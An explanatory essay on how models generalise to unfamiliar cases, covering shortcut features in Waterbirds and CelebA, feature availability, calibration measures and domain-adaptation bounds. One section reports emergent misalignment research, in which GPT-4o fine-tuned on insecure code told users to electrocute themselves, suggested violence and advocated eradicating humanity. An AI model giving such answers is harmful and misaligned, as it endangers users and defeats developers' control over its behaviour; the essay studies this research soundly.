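# Generalisation to unfamiliar cases: how reliable it is, and whether a model's confidence should follow obvious shared features

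## The question, and what features, shift and confidence are

Generalisation, in machine learning, is a trained model's ability to give right answers on cases outside its training examples. Researchers usually measure it on a random part of the data that they held back from training, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Once people put the model to use, it may be given unfamiliar cases, which are rare or absent in the range of cases it learned from. It can then rely only on the features that a new case shares with the old ones. The questions are how often such answers are right, whether the model's confidence in them is any guide to their accuracy, and whether that confidence should rise when the shared features are obvious.

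Suppose a classifier is trained to decide whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. In its training photographs, nearly all the waterbirds have water behind them and nearly all the landbirds have trees. It is then given a photograph of a gull in a forest. The bird's shape points to "waterbird" and the trees point to "landbird", and both were common in its training photographs.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built this test, called Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. In the training set of 4,795 pictures, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land, so only 56 pictures showed a waterbird on land. A ResNet50 (a standard image-recognition network)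 learned to classify every training picture correctly. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3% when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted as in training, but its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) identifies that combination as the waterbird on land. It makes up 1.2% of the training pictures, so a network could get every such case wrong and lose little more than one point of average accuracy.

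People easily confuse whether a classifier is right about the gull in the forest with whether its confidence matches its accuracy. If a classifier is wrong about 40% of such birds, it does less harm when it reports 60% confidence in its answers about them than when it reports 99%. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this on Waterbirds and four other datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, and found that the groups with the lowest accuracy had disproportionately many confident wrong answers.

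Accuracy on familiar cases cannot show which shared feature produced the answer and the confidence, because a landbird's shape and the forest behind it both lead to the right answer. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average under the training proportions and 0% on both rare combinations. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, their network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to what the background-only rule would give. Full training raised the worst-group score to 60.0%, so the finished network was probably using both the bird and the background.

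### Features, and why a good predictor can be a bad guide

The training distribution is the range of cases that the training examples came from, together with how often each case occurs. A feature is any property of the input that the model can extract and use in its answer. A core feature, such as the bird's shape here, defines the right answer. A shortcut feature, such as the background, goes with the right answer in training but does not define it. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) calls these core and spurious attributes, while *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls them invariant and spurious features. A feature's availability (how easily a model extracts it) is different from its predictivity (how often it points to the right answer in training).

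Predictivity also differs from stability, which is how well a feature's link to the right answer holds when circumstances change. Yu and colleagues describe an artificial dataset in which the difference is easy to calculate. The core feature X is a random number with variance E², where E stands for the environment. The answer Y is X plus random noise, also of variance E². The shortcut S is Y plus noise of variance 1. The best straight-line prediction of Y from X has slope 1 in every environment, while the best one from S has slope 2E²/(2E² + 1), which changes with E.

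Suppose training happens at E = 3. The shortcut then predicts Y with a mean squared error of about 0.95, and the core feature with an error of 9, so a learner that minimises training error will rely heavily on the shortcut. If E then changes to 0.5 and the learned slopes stay the same, the core feature's error falls to 0.25. The shortcut's error is 0.90, which is worse than the 0.5 from always guessing the average of Y. The learner could not have detected this problem from the training data at E = 3 alone.

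### Four kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training and its later use in P(x, y), the probability of encountering input x with correct answer y. This definition is broad, so it helps to ask which part of P has changed.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but each input keeps its right answer, as when a classifier trained on photographs of birds is given paintings of them. The class frequencies may also change while each class looks the same as before. Fewer than a quarter of the Waterbirds training pictures show waterbirds, but a camera in a harbour might photograph little else. There may also be classes that were absent from training, which *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text together, calls semantic shift. If a squirrel runs past the camera, both of the classifier's possible answers are wrong. Detecting inputs from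 new classes is a research field of its own, and Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025) count five related problems within it in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*.

Lastly, the link between input and answer may change, so that the same picture has a different right answer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out a known labelling mistake in Waterbirds, where three species labelled "waterbird" should be labelled as landbirds. Correcting the labels creates this kind of shift for every classifier trained on the old ones. The mistake also means that some of the answers counted as errors in the 60.0% figure are probably correct. The same paper tested a subtler shift by changing the mix of species inside the rare group. PDE, an earlier training method, had done slightly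 better than its rivals on the original test, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% under this shift.

The kind of shift that the gull in the forest represents depends on how much of the picture one describes. For the whole image, it is a change of inputs, since a gull is a waterbird wherever it stands. If one describes only the background, the link to the answer has changed. About 1.6% of the birds on land were waterbirds in training, while 22% are in the test set, going by the counts in *Out of Spuriousity* (2024). The overall share of waterbirds is nearly the same in both sets, so the problem is not a change in class frequencies. *Change is Hard* (2023) calls this situation spurious correlation and separates it from imbalanced classes, imbalanced attributes and attributes that were absent from training, such as a snow background. Its formal analysis also implies that when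 an attribute goes with a label in training, its presence raises the model's confidence in that label.

### What "distant" can mean

We would expect answers to get worse as cases get further from the training data. At the extreme, Yu and colleagues state that no model can generalise when the test cases bear no resemblance to the training cases. Short of that, distance only has a meaning once someone specifies which features to measure it in. The gull in the forest resembles some 3,500 training pictures of birds on land in its background, and about 1,100 pictures of waterbirds in its shape. Only the combination is unusual. Comparing pixels one by one would give yet another set of neighbours, perhaps pictures with the same amount of green.

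One attempt to avoid the choice uses only geometry. Each training example is a point in space, with one dimension for each number that describes it. The convex hull of these points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around pins. A new case is an interpolation if it falls inside the hull and an extrapolation if it falls outside. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives this definition, which fits the common intuition that models do well inside the range of their data and badly beyond it.

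Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that the intuition cannot be right, because in high dimensions practically nothing falls inside the hull. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its surface, so new points keep turning up at the edge, beyond the old ones. The outer 5% of the radius holds about a tenth of a disc's area, but over 99% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. The theorem concerns the limit, but as a rough guide to scale, putting d = 100 into the formula gives about eleven trillion examples, and even a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions.

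They then checked real images, using both the pixels and a network's internal description of each image. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, they randomly picked some of the 512 numbers that a trained network computes for each picture. With 10 of the numbers, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) had earlier reported a similar result for pixels and internal representations. Yet networks classify most of these test images correctly. If nearly every new case is an extrapolation, we can't use the term to separate the cases a model will get right from those it will get wrong. Balestriero and colleagues drew the same conclusion and asked for a better geometric definition.

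Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied directly in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, arguing that images occupy a thin curved sheet within the huge space of possible pixel values and that one should measure along the sheet. Balestriero and colleagues had foreseen this objection. They showed that even points along a single bent curve fall outside the hull as the surrounding space grows, because the result depends on the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. Bonnasse-Gahot accepts this geometric result but disputes the choice of coordinates. For example, two artificial neurons might each respond most strongly to a different place on a line. A position between two training positions lies between them on that line. But when one neuron's activity is plotted against the other's, the line becomes an arc, and the straight chord joining the two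 training points misses every point on the arc between them.

He trained small networks on handwritten digits and on small natural images, then compressed the 128 activities of each network's last hidden layer into a few numbers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the network's accuracy, and in that smaller space almost all test images lay inside the hull. With 16 numbers, about half did, so he could compare images inside the hull with those outside it. Being inside the hull was an unreliable sign of a correct answer. Distance to the nearest training example was a much better one, except for some distance measures on the weakest networks.

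The reply seems right, and distance to nearby examples is surely more useful to know than whether an image lies inside a hull. But both sides tested on images from the same distribution as the training images, so neither result shows what happens after a shift. Distance measured in a network's own representation also depends on what the network learned to represent. If the last layer of the bird classifier mostly encodes background, the gull in the forest will be represented very close to many landbirds from the training data, on the wrong side of the boundary.

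### Confidence, calibration and ranking

A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2.2 for "landbird" and 0 for "waterbird" give 90% and 10%. The model's confidence is the probability that it gives, or that people read it as giving, to its answer being right. In this example it is 90%. The formula produces such a number for any picture, including the one of the squirrel.

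A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. Suppose the bird classifier gives 100 answers at 90% confidence on familiar pictures, and 90 are right. It is perfectly calibrated on those pictures. If it gives another 100 answers at 90% confidence after a shift and only 60 are right, its confidence overstates its accuracy by 30 percentage points.

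Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such gaps into one number. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. In the example the ECE is 0 before the shift and 0.30 after it. Because the measure is an average, a rare group can hide in it. A 40-point gap on the waterbirds on land, at 1.2% of cases, adds at most half a percentage point to the total.

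AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. If right answers are the positives and wrong answers the negatives, it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect scores give 1 (*Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, 2023).

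A score can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose that, of the 100 answers after the shift, the 60 right ones carry 92% confidence and the 40 wrong ones 87%. The average is still 90%. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, and a user who discards everything below 90% is left with no errors. But someone who trusts the 87% expects about 35 of those 40 answers to be right, when none are. With the two levels in separate bins, the ECE is about 0.40. Conversely, if all 100 answers carry 60% confidence and 60 are right, the ECE is 0 but the AUROC is 0.5, because every answer has the same score. Bad ranking defeats abstention (declining to answer when confidence is low), while bad calibration misleads anyone who has to weigh the stated odds, so which failure matters more depends on the use.

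AUROC can also fall below 0.5, in which case higher-confidence answers are more likely to be wrong. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in the worst group of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to name the hair colour and gender is the shortcut. In the worst group of Waterbirds, raising the confidence threshold sometimes increased accuracy a little and sometimes lowered it. Averaged over all groups, accuracy still rose with the threshold on all five of their datasets.

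## What makes a feature obvious, and to whom

The confident errors on Waterbirds and CelebA suggest that networks rely too heavily on backgrounds and gender. Training statistics explain only part of this. The background usually matches the bird in training, but a network will often rely on one feature and neglect another that predicts the answer equally well. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, attribute this preference to availability (how easily a model extracts a feature), which is probably the most exact meaning of "obvious to the model".

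By 2020, several groups had shown that networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by texture, while people go by shape, as Hermann and colleagues recount. A hairless cat has wrinkled skin like an elephant's, so a network that relies on texture may misclassify it. Other researchers described a simplicity bias, a tendency of networks to learn simple rules over complicated ones. Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that when two features of an image were equally predictive, networks typically came to represent the one that was easier to extract from the untrained network with a linear formula. In some cases, the networks relied on a feature with a linear relationship to the answer even when a nonlinear feature was more predictive.

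Availability is easy to confuse with predictivity and stability. For example, one dataset in Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, sets the task of telling the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 95% of the low digits are red and 95% of the high digits are blue, but in the test set colour is unrelated to the digit. Colour therefore has a predictivity of 0.95 and no stability. Its availability is the same in both sets, because red is as easy to extract from a test picture as from a training picture.

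What people notice differs too. Anyone looking at these digits would see the colour but, knowing the task, ignore it. Conversely, some networks have classified pictures by a single telltale pixel that few people would spot.

The idea of availability can become circular. Hermann and colleagues use the term for whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than a purely statistical account would predict. If we infer a feature's availability from a network's use of it, we can't then cite availability to explain that use. Researchers have to set the availability in advance and see whether the network's behaviour follows.

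### Setting availability by hand

Hermann and colleagues did this with artificial data. Each case has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. These follow bell curves with variance 1, centred on yμ_s and yμ_c. The sign of each number predicts the label, more reliably when μ is larger. A μ of 1.282 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and 1.036 gives 0.85. Within each class, the two features have a correlation of 0.6.

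The network never receives the two numbers directly. The procedure multiplies each one by an amplification factor α, lays it along its own random direction w in a 100-dimensional space, and adds the results:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Amplification stands for anything that makes a feature bigger in the input, or repeats it more often, without changing how well it predicts the label. A second control, nesting, first passes a feature through one or more layers of a random network. With more layers, a learner has to undo more scrambling to recover the feature.

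After training, they tested each network on 900 probes that evenly covered the possible combinations of the two features. Half were conflict probes, in which the core feature and the shortcut feature point to different answers. They calculated each network's reliance on the shortcut from its answers. Reliance is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. If a classifier always gives the shared answer when the features agree, its reliance is 2q − 1, where q is the share of conflict probes on which it follows the shortcut.

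Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable, because the shortcut does carry information about the label. They therefore subtracted the reliance of the statistically optimal classifier for the same data:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Hermann and colleagues kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.90 and varied the shortcut. When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, the bias towards the shortcut remained even when the shortcut was less predictive, for instance at a predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification ratio of 64. They conclude that networks can rely more on the more available feature than on the more predictive one.

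This conclusion needs some care, because a positive bias only means that a network relies on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does. When the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90, their settings imply that the optimal classifier follows the core feature on about 84% of the conflict probes, which is a reliance of −0.67. They plot the decision boundary of one trained network with a bias of 0.53. If its shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85, this network would still follow the core feature on about 57% of the conflict probes, so it would overuse the shortcut but still rely more on the core feature. This complication disappears when the predictivities are equal, because the optimal classifier relies on both features equally.

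The bias also depends on the network. Linear networks had almost none, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units, either ReLU or tanh, was enough to produce it. Deeper networks had more bias on the same data. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When the two features were equally large but the core feature was more deeply scrambled, networks over-relied on the plain one. The nesting result comes from only three runs per setting, compared with ten for amplification.

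### Circles, birds and smiles

Hermann and colleagues adapted the experiment to images by drawing a circle and a square on each one and colouring them according to the two hidden numbers, with the circle as the shortcut. They then trained a ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, and varied the circle's area from 400 to 2,000 pixels. When the two colours were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle increased with its size relative to the square. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the bias persisted even if the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's. A background usually covers many more pixels than the bird in front of it, so size alone may explain some of the networks' reliance on backgrounds.

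They also returned to Waterbirds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99, raised the background's predictivity step by step, and trained networks on each version. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and dropped on pictures where they conflicted. The optimal classifier's accuracy changed far less. The same thing happened on CelebA, where the core feature was the dataset's label "attractive" and the other feature was a smile. (This is a strange choice of core feature, since attractiveness is a matter of opinion and a smile may well affect the opinion.)

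So the networks used the background more than its predictivity justified, and Hermann and colleagues infer that it was more available than the bird. That inference alone would be circular again, but they also changed availability directly by enlarging the bird, removing squares of background around it, turning the background grey, blurring its fine detail or adding noise. Networks then relied more on the bird. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer retrained, was also sensitive to these changes.

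Some of the changes make better tests than others. Removing eight squares of background or adding heavy noise may leave too little to tell water from land, which would reduce the background's predictivity as well as its availability. Enlarging the bird seems a better test if enough background stays visible, although it both shrinks the background and makes the bird easier to extract. Together with the results from the circles and the artificial vectors, these experiments are good evidence that availability has its own effect.

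### A formula for the trade-off

Hermann and colleagues also tried to derive the bias mathematically. They started from the idea that a very wide neural network learns approximately like kernel regression, a much simpler method. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new case from the answers to the training cases, using a fixed measure of similarity between cases. For a wide network, this measure is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which depends on the network's design.

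They calculated how sensitive the predictions are to the availability of each feature. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal, whatever the availabilities, so there is no bias. In a ReLU network they differ, and this expression gives the direction of the bias:

sign((a1²μ1² − a2²μ2²)(a1 − a2))

The a's are the availabilities of the two features, and the μ's determine their predictivities. A result of +1 means a bias towards the more available feature, and −1 means a bias towards the less available one.

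If feature 1 is a shortcut with predictivity 0.85 and feature 2 is a core feature with predictivity 0.90, then μ1 is about 1.036 and μ2 is about 1.282. Suppose the core feature's availability, a2, is 1. If the shortcut's availability, a1, is 1.1, the first bracket is about 1.30 − 1.64, which is negative, and the second is positive. Their product is therefore negative, and the bias is towards the core feature, even though it is less available. If a1 is 1.5, the first bracket is about 2.42 − 1.64, and the bias is towards the shortcut. The bias switches between the two features where a1μ1 = a2μ2, at an availability ratio of 1.282/1.036, or about 1.24. When both features are equally predictive, the bias is always towards the more available one.

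On this account, a 24% advantage in availability outweighs five percentage points of predictivity. But the experiments do not test that number closely, since the ratios singled out above were 4 and 64. The formula also does not give the strength of the bias. The two sensitivities are derivatives that are equal for the first eight orders and differ only at the ninth, so the formula alone does not show that the effect matters in practice.

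The proof assumes an extremely wide two-layer network and replaces the true similarity function of ReLU networks with a quadratic. The fit is only fair, since for two inputs at right angles the true function gives 0.318 and the quadratic gives 0.265. The proof also assumes that the cases within each class are tightly clustered. This assumption is the hardest to accept, because the spread within a class is why a feature with predictivity 0.85 is wrong 15% of the time. With no spread, both features would predict perfectly. The figure of 1.24 therefore illustrates how the trade-off works but is not a reliable threshold for real networks.

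Lim and colleagues call the small-spread assumption "somewhat risky" and drop it. They study linear networks on data in which most cases belong to clusters that the shortcut separates. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the weight that the trained network gives to the direction of cluster k has the size

w_k = π_k m_k / (V + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the cases, m_k is the distance of its centre from the origin, and V is the average variance within clusters.

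Suppose 95% of the cases lie in the shortcut's direction and 5% in another, with both centres at distance 1. If V is 1, the weights are about 0.49 and 0.05, so the shortcut counts ten times as much. If V is 0.01, the weights are about 0.99 and 0.83, which are almost balanced. So even a linear network can depend mainly on a shortcut, but this effect is barely visible under the small-spread assumption.

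This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because the two studies measure different things. The weights in Lim and colleagues' formula are the best linear fit to lopsided data, so a network that learns them has no shortcut bias in the sense of relying on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does. Their shortcut dominates because it is common in the training data, whereas the amplified features dominated because they were large.

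In their theory, both kinds of dominance affect the speed of learning. The kernel splits the learning problem into separate directions, each with an eigenvalue λ. The remaining error in a direction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. If one direction has four times the eigenvalue of another, its error falls to 2% of its starting value in the time the other's takes to fall to 37%. Features that are common or large in the input tend to have large eigenvalues, so networks learn them first.

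### The same pictures and a different network

Lim and colleagues used this idea to measure availability in ordinary networks. For any labelling of the training pictures, such as "red" against "blue", they calculate how well it lines up with the directions that the network learns fastest. On digits with a small patch in the corner, the patch's availability increased as they enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. On Waterbirds and CelebA, shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels.

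The evidence from the photographs is weaker than it seems, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at the networks' answers to each group of test pictures, so the labels were bound to resemble those answers. In Waterbirds, the chosen shortcut label counts a bird as a waterbird only if it is on water, and it differs from the true label on only about 1% of the training pictures. The networks' test answers matched the shortcut label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%. For CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. The average difference in availability on Waterbirds, under the standard training loss, was 0.015, with a variation of 0.045 across five runs. The measured availability of a shortcut also rose as its correlation with the true label rose, so the measure does not fully separate availability from predictivity.

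In one of two smaller but more informative experiments in the same work, the task was to tell cats from dogs when 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs were dark. For a ResNet-18 that started from random weights, the shortcut label (dark or light) was more available than the true label early and late in training, and the network's answers depended on the shortcut. For a ResNet-18 that had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the true label was more available throughout. The photographs were the same in both cases, so whether a feature is obvious depends on what a network has learned before.

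In the other experiment, the measure failed to reveal a shortcut. The researchers shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from scratch. It first learned to call every bird a landbird, which is right for 78% of the training pictures, and only later began to rely on the background. The background's measured availability stayed below that of the true label, yet the network's answers on test pictures agreed more with the background than with the true label.

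### When people miss the feature

In all these picture experiments, the researchers could name both features. A model may also respond to a feature of its training data that nobody thought to name. Emergent misalignment is probably the best-known example. It can occur when a language model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a small, specialised dataset. The model learns some narrow bad behaviour and then also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.

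Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on a dataset of programming examples and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and advocated the eradication of humanity.

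*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in control experiments, neither secure code nor insecure code with an educational framing produced the effect. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause it, and the code's implied purpose apparently matters.

A programmer who reviewed the dataset would have described it as Python code with security flaws. A question about how to earn money quickly involves neither, so that description leaves out whatever linked the dataset to the question for the model. Wang and colleagues also observe that people would use different concepts to describe the training task and its effect on the model.

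How obvious the errors were to people also made little difference to how strong the effect was. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. In one version the advice was blatantly wrong, for example that a person should never see a doctor, and in the other the mistakes were subtle. The subtle version led to slightly more misalignment. This may be partly because the scoring excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on blatant errors gave more of them.

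Reported rates of emergent misalignment vary widely. Usually, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Wang and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Turner and co-workers in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) quotes a rate of only 4.01% after fine-tuning on misaligned code. In its own experiments with harmless data, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned when the data was about unusual aesthetic tastes, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) when it was about scatological preferences. If harmless data can produce as much misalignment as malicious code, a low rate is weak evidence that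 malice in the data was responsible.

Domingues and colleagues point out that such rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that they can reflect a general loss of ability as well as misalignment. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and used 3,202 test items instead of the usual handful. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. The effect therefore seems real, although models with nearly the same overall rate often showed different harmful behaviours.

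Researchers disagree about which feature of the data is responsible. Wang and colleagues think that the model learns many characters from its original training text, including villains. Villains are more likely to give bad code and bad advice, so fine-tuning on such data can reduce the training error by making a villain character more active, which also brings out the character's other behaviour. Using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features, they found a feature that is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Fine-tuning on data that was only 5% bad already made the feature more active, although tests found no misalignment at that level. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter,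 Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. Strengthening single features induced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from similar cases. They measured the distance of 822 prompts from the centre of the fine-tuning data in the original model's representation. Prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 neighbouring prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation, so the link is probably weaker for single prompts. But the finding fits well with the experiments on pictures. A coding request and a question about money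 may look unrelated to people and still be close together in the model's representation.

They also converted some of the datasets from advice to code or from code to advice, without changing the content. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average, even though few people would consider the format the important part of bad medical advice.

Their case against the villain account is less convincing. When they instructed four models to act evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08, so they conclude that fine-tuning does something other than switch the model to an evil character. But the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and for one model, Olmo, the instruction produced about the same correlation as fine-tuning. Both explanations could also be partly right, if a character becomes active to different degrees on different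 prompts.

Distance from the training data does not predict the effects of very small changes to a question. Li and colleagues added random tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of eight standard questions. This barely changed the meaning, but the harmfulness scores for variants of the same question spread over 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance had almost no correlation with these differences. A direction fitted to the model's internal activity predicted them moderately well, so they were not purely random. But a person reading the questions could not have known which ones would draw the worst answers.

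*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another explanation, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes to test this by preserving that ability during harmful fine-tuning and seeing whether the harmful shift still occurs. Soligo and co-workers, whom Li and colleagues cite, argue that broad misalignment is easier for a model to learn than the narrow task alone. This comes closest to an explanation by availability, though there is no optimal classifier for comparison, as there was with the artificial data. Domingues and colleagues note that the evidence for each explanation comes from a different mix of models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet properly tested the explanations against one another.

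Researchers can overlook such features in their own experiments too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. They then noticed that the safe answers in their dataset were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

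## How accuracy holds up on unfamiliar cases

If researchers can overlook a feature in their own data, they can't list in advance everything that might go wrong when a model meets new cases. Learning theory gets around part of this problem, because it can limit the error rate without specifying which features a model uses. Suppose a spam filter learns from the labelled email of existing users and then has to sort the email of a new user. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

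error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½d + λ

The divergence, d, measures how different the two sets of inputs are. Any two rules that the learner could have chosen may disagree at different rates on the old cases and the new ones, and ½d is the largest gap between those rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates on the old and new cases for the single rule that does best on both sets together.

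The proof compares the trained rule, h, with the best joint rule, h*. On a new case, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on new cases than on old ones, and on an old case they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. The error of h on new cases is therefore at most its error on old cases, plus ½d, plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors on old and new cases.

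Ben-David and colleagues estimate d by training a second classifier to tell old messages from new ones, which requires only unlabelled email from both sources. The better this classifier does, the larger d is. But estimating λ requires the right answers for the new cases, because λ includes an error rate on them.

For example, suppose newsletters make up 30% of everyone's email, and existing users want them but a new user considers them spam. Both inboxes contain the same kinds of message, so d is 0. Any rule must misclassify each newsletter for either the existing users or the new one, so λ is at least 0.30. If a filter has a 5% error rate for existing users, and all those errors are on other messages, its error rate for the new user is 35%. The filter would look safe based on its 5% error rate and the unlabelled email, so the new user has to mark some messages before anyone can find the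 problem.

*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) therefore calls λ "non-estimable" without labels from the new source, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) interprets λ as how hard the problem was to begin with. Ben-David and colleagues regard a small λ as the most relevant case in practice, since people mostly agree about what is spam. This assumes that some available rule relies on features stable enough to work on both the old and new sources.

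Training a network to represent old and new cases alike can shrink d, but this may not lower the limit, because λ can grow. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a test of one such network, in which the best joint rule had a much higher error on the network's features than on those of an ordinary pretrained network.

The limit is also very loose. In the Waterbirds training set, a rule that uses only the background and a rule that uses only the bird disagree on 5% of the pictures. On a new set of only waterbirds on land, they disagree on every picture. If the network could have learned either rule, ½d is at least 0.95. Adding the fully trained network's average error of 2.7% puts the limit for these pictures at 97.7% or more, far above the network's actual error of about 40%. The limit has to be this high because it also covers the background-only rule,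 which gets every one of these pictures wrong.

The full theorem adds an allowance for the error in estimating d from a sample. The allowance depends on the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. It is 1.78 for a VC dimension of 100, which is tiny for a modern network, with 10,000 unlabelled examples from each source and 95% certainty. No error rate can exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing when the allowance alone is this large. With a million examples from each source, the allowance is still 0.22. The theorem identifies the quantities that matter, but we need experiments to find out how accurate models are.

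### Accuracy on the line

The experiments have mostly been more encouraging. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large image networks. They tested each model on held-back cases from its training distribution and on cases from a shifted one. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models usually fell close to a straight line.

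The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a later re-creation of it. For satellite pictures taken several years after the training pictures, it accounted for 98.4%. It fit less well for photographs of wild animals from cameras in new locations, accounting for 88.1% of the variation among networks pretrained on ImageNet and 53.6% among networks trained from scratch.

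The line is straight only on a particular scale. Miller and colleagues convert each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. In one of their simulations, the line has a slope of 0.7, so a model with 84.1% accuracy before the shift falls to 75.8%, and one with 97.7% falls to 91.9%. Both lose accuracy, but the better model loses less. The line therefore shows that models keep their ranking after the shift, not that they are reliable on unfamiliar cases. The size of the drop depends on the slope, which differs from one shift to another.

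Training CIFAR-10 models for longer, changing the network's settings or using anything from 1% to 80% of the training data affected their accuracy on both familiar and new cases, but the same line still related the two. For data shifts like these, people can therefore improve accuracy on new cases by improving it on familiar ones.

To find out why accuracy drops, Miller and colleagues also took networks trained on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10, and tested them on both the original CIFAR-10 pictures and the re-creation. Their training shouldn't have given them an advantage on the original set. The accuracy gap was smaller than usual but didn't disappear, so some of the usual loss probably comes from fitting the training distribution too closely, and some from the new pictures being harder for current methods, though people do about equally well on both sets.

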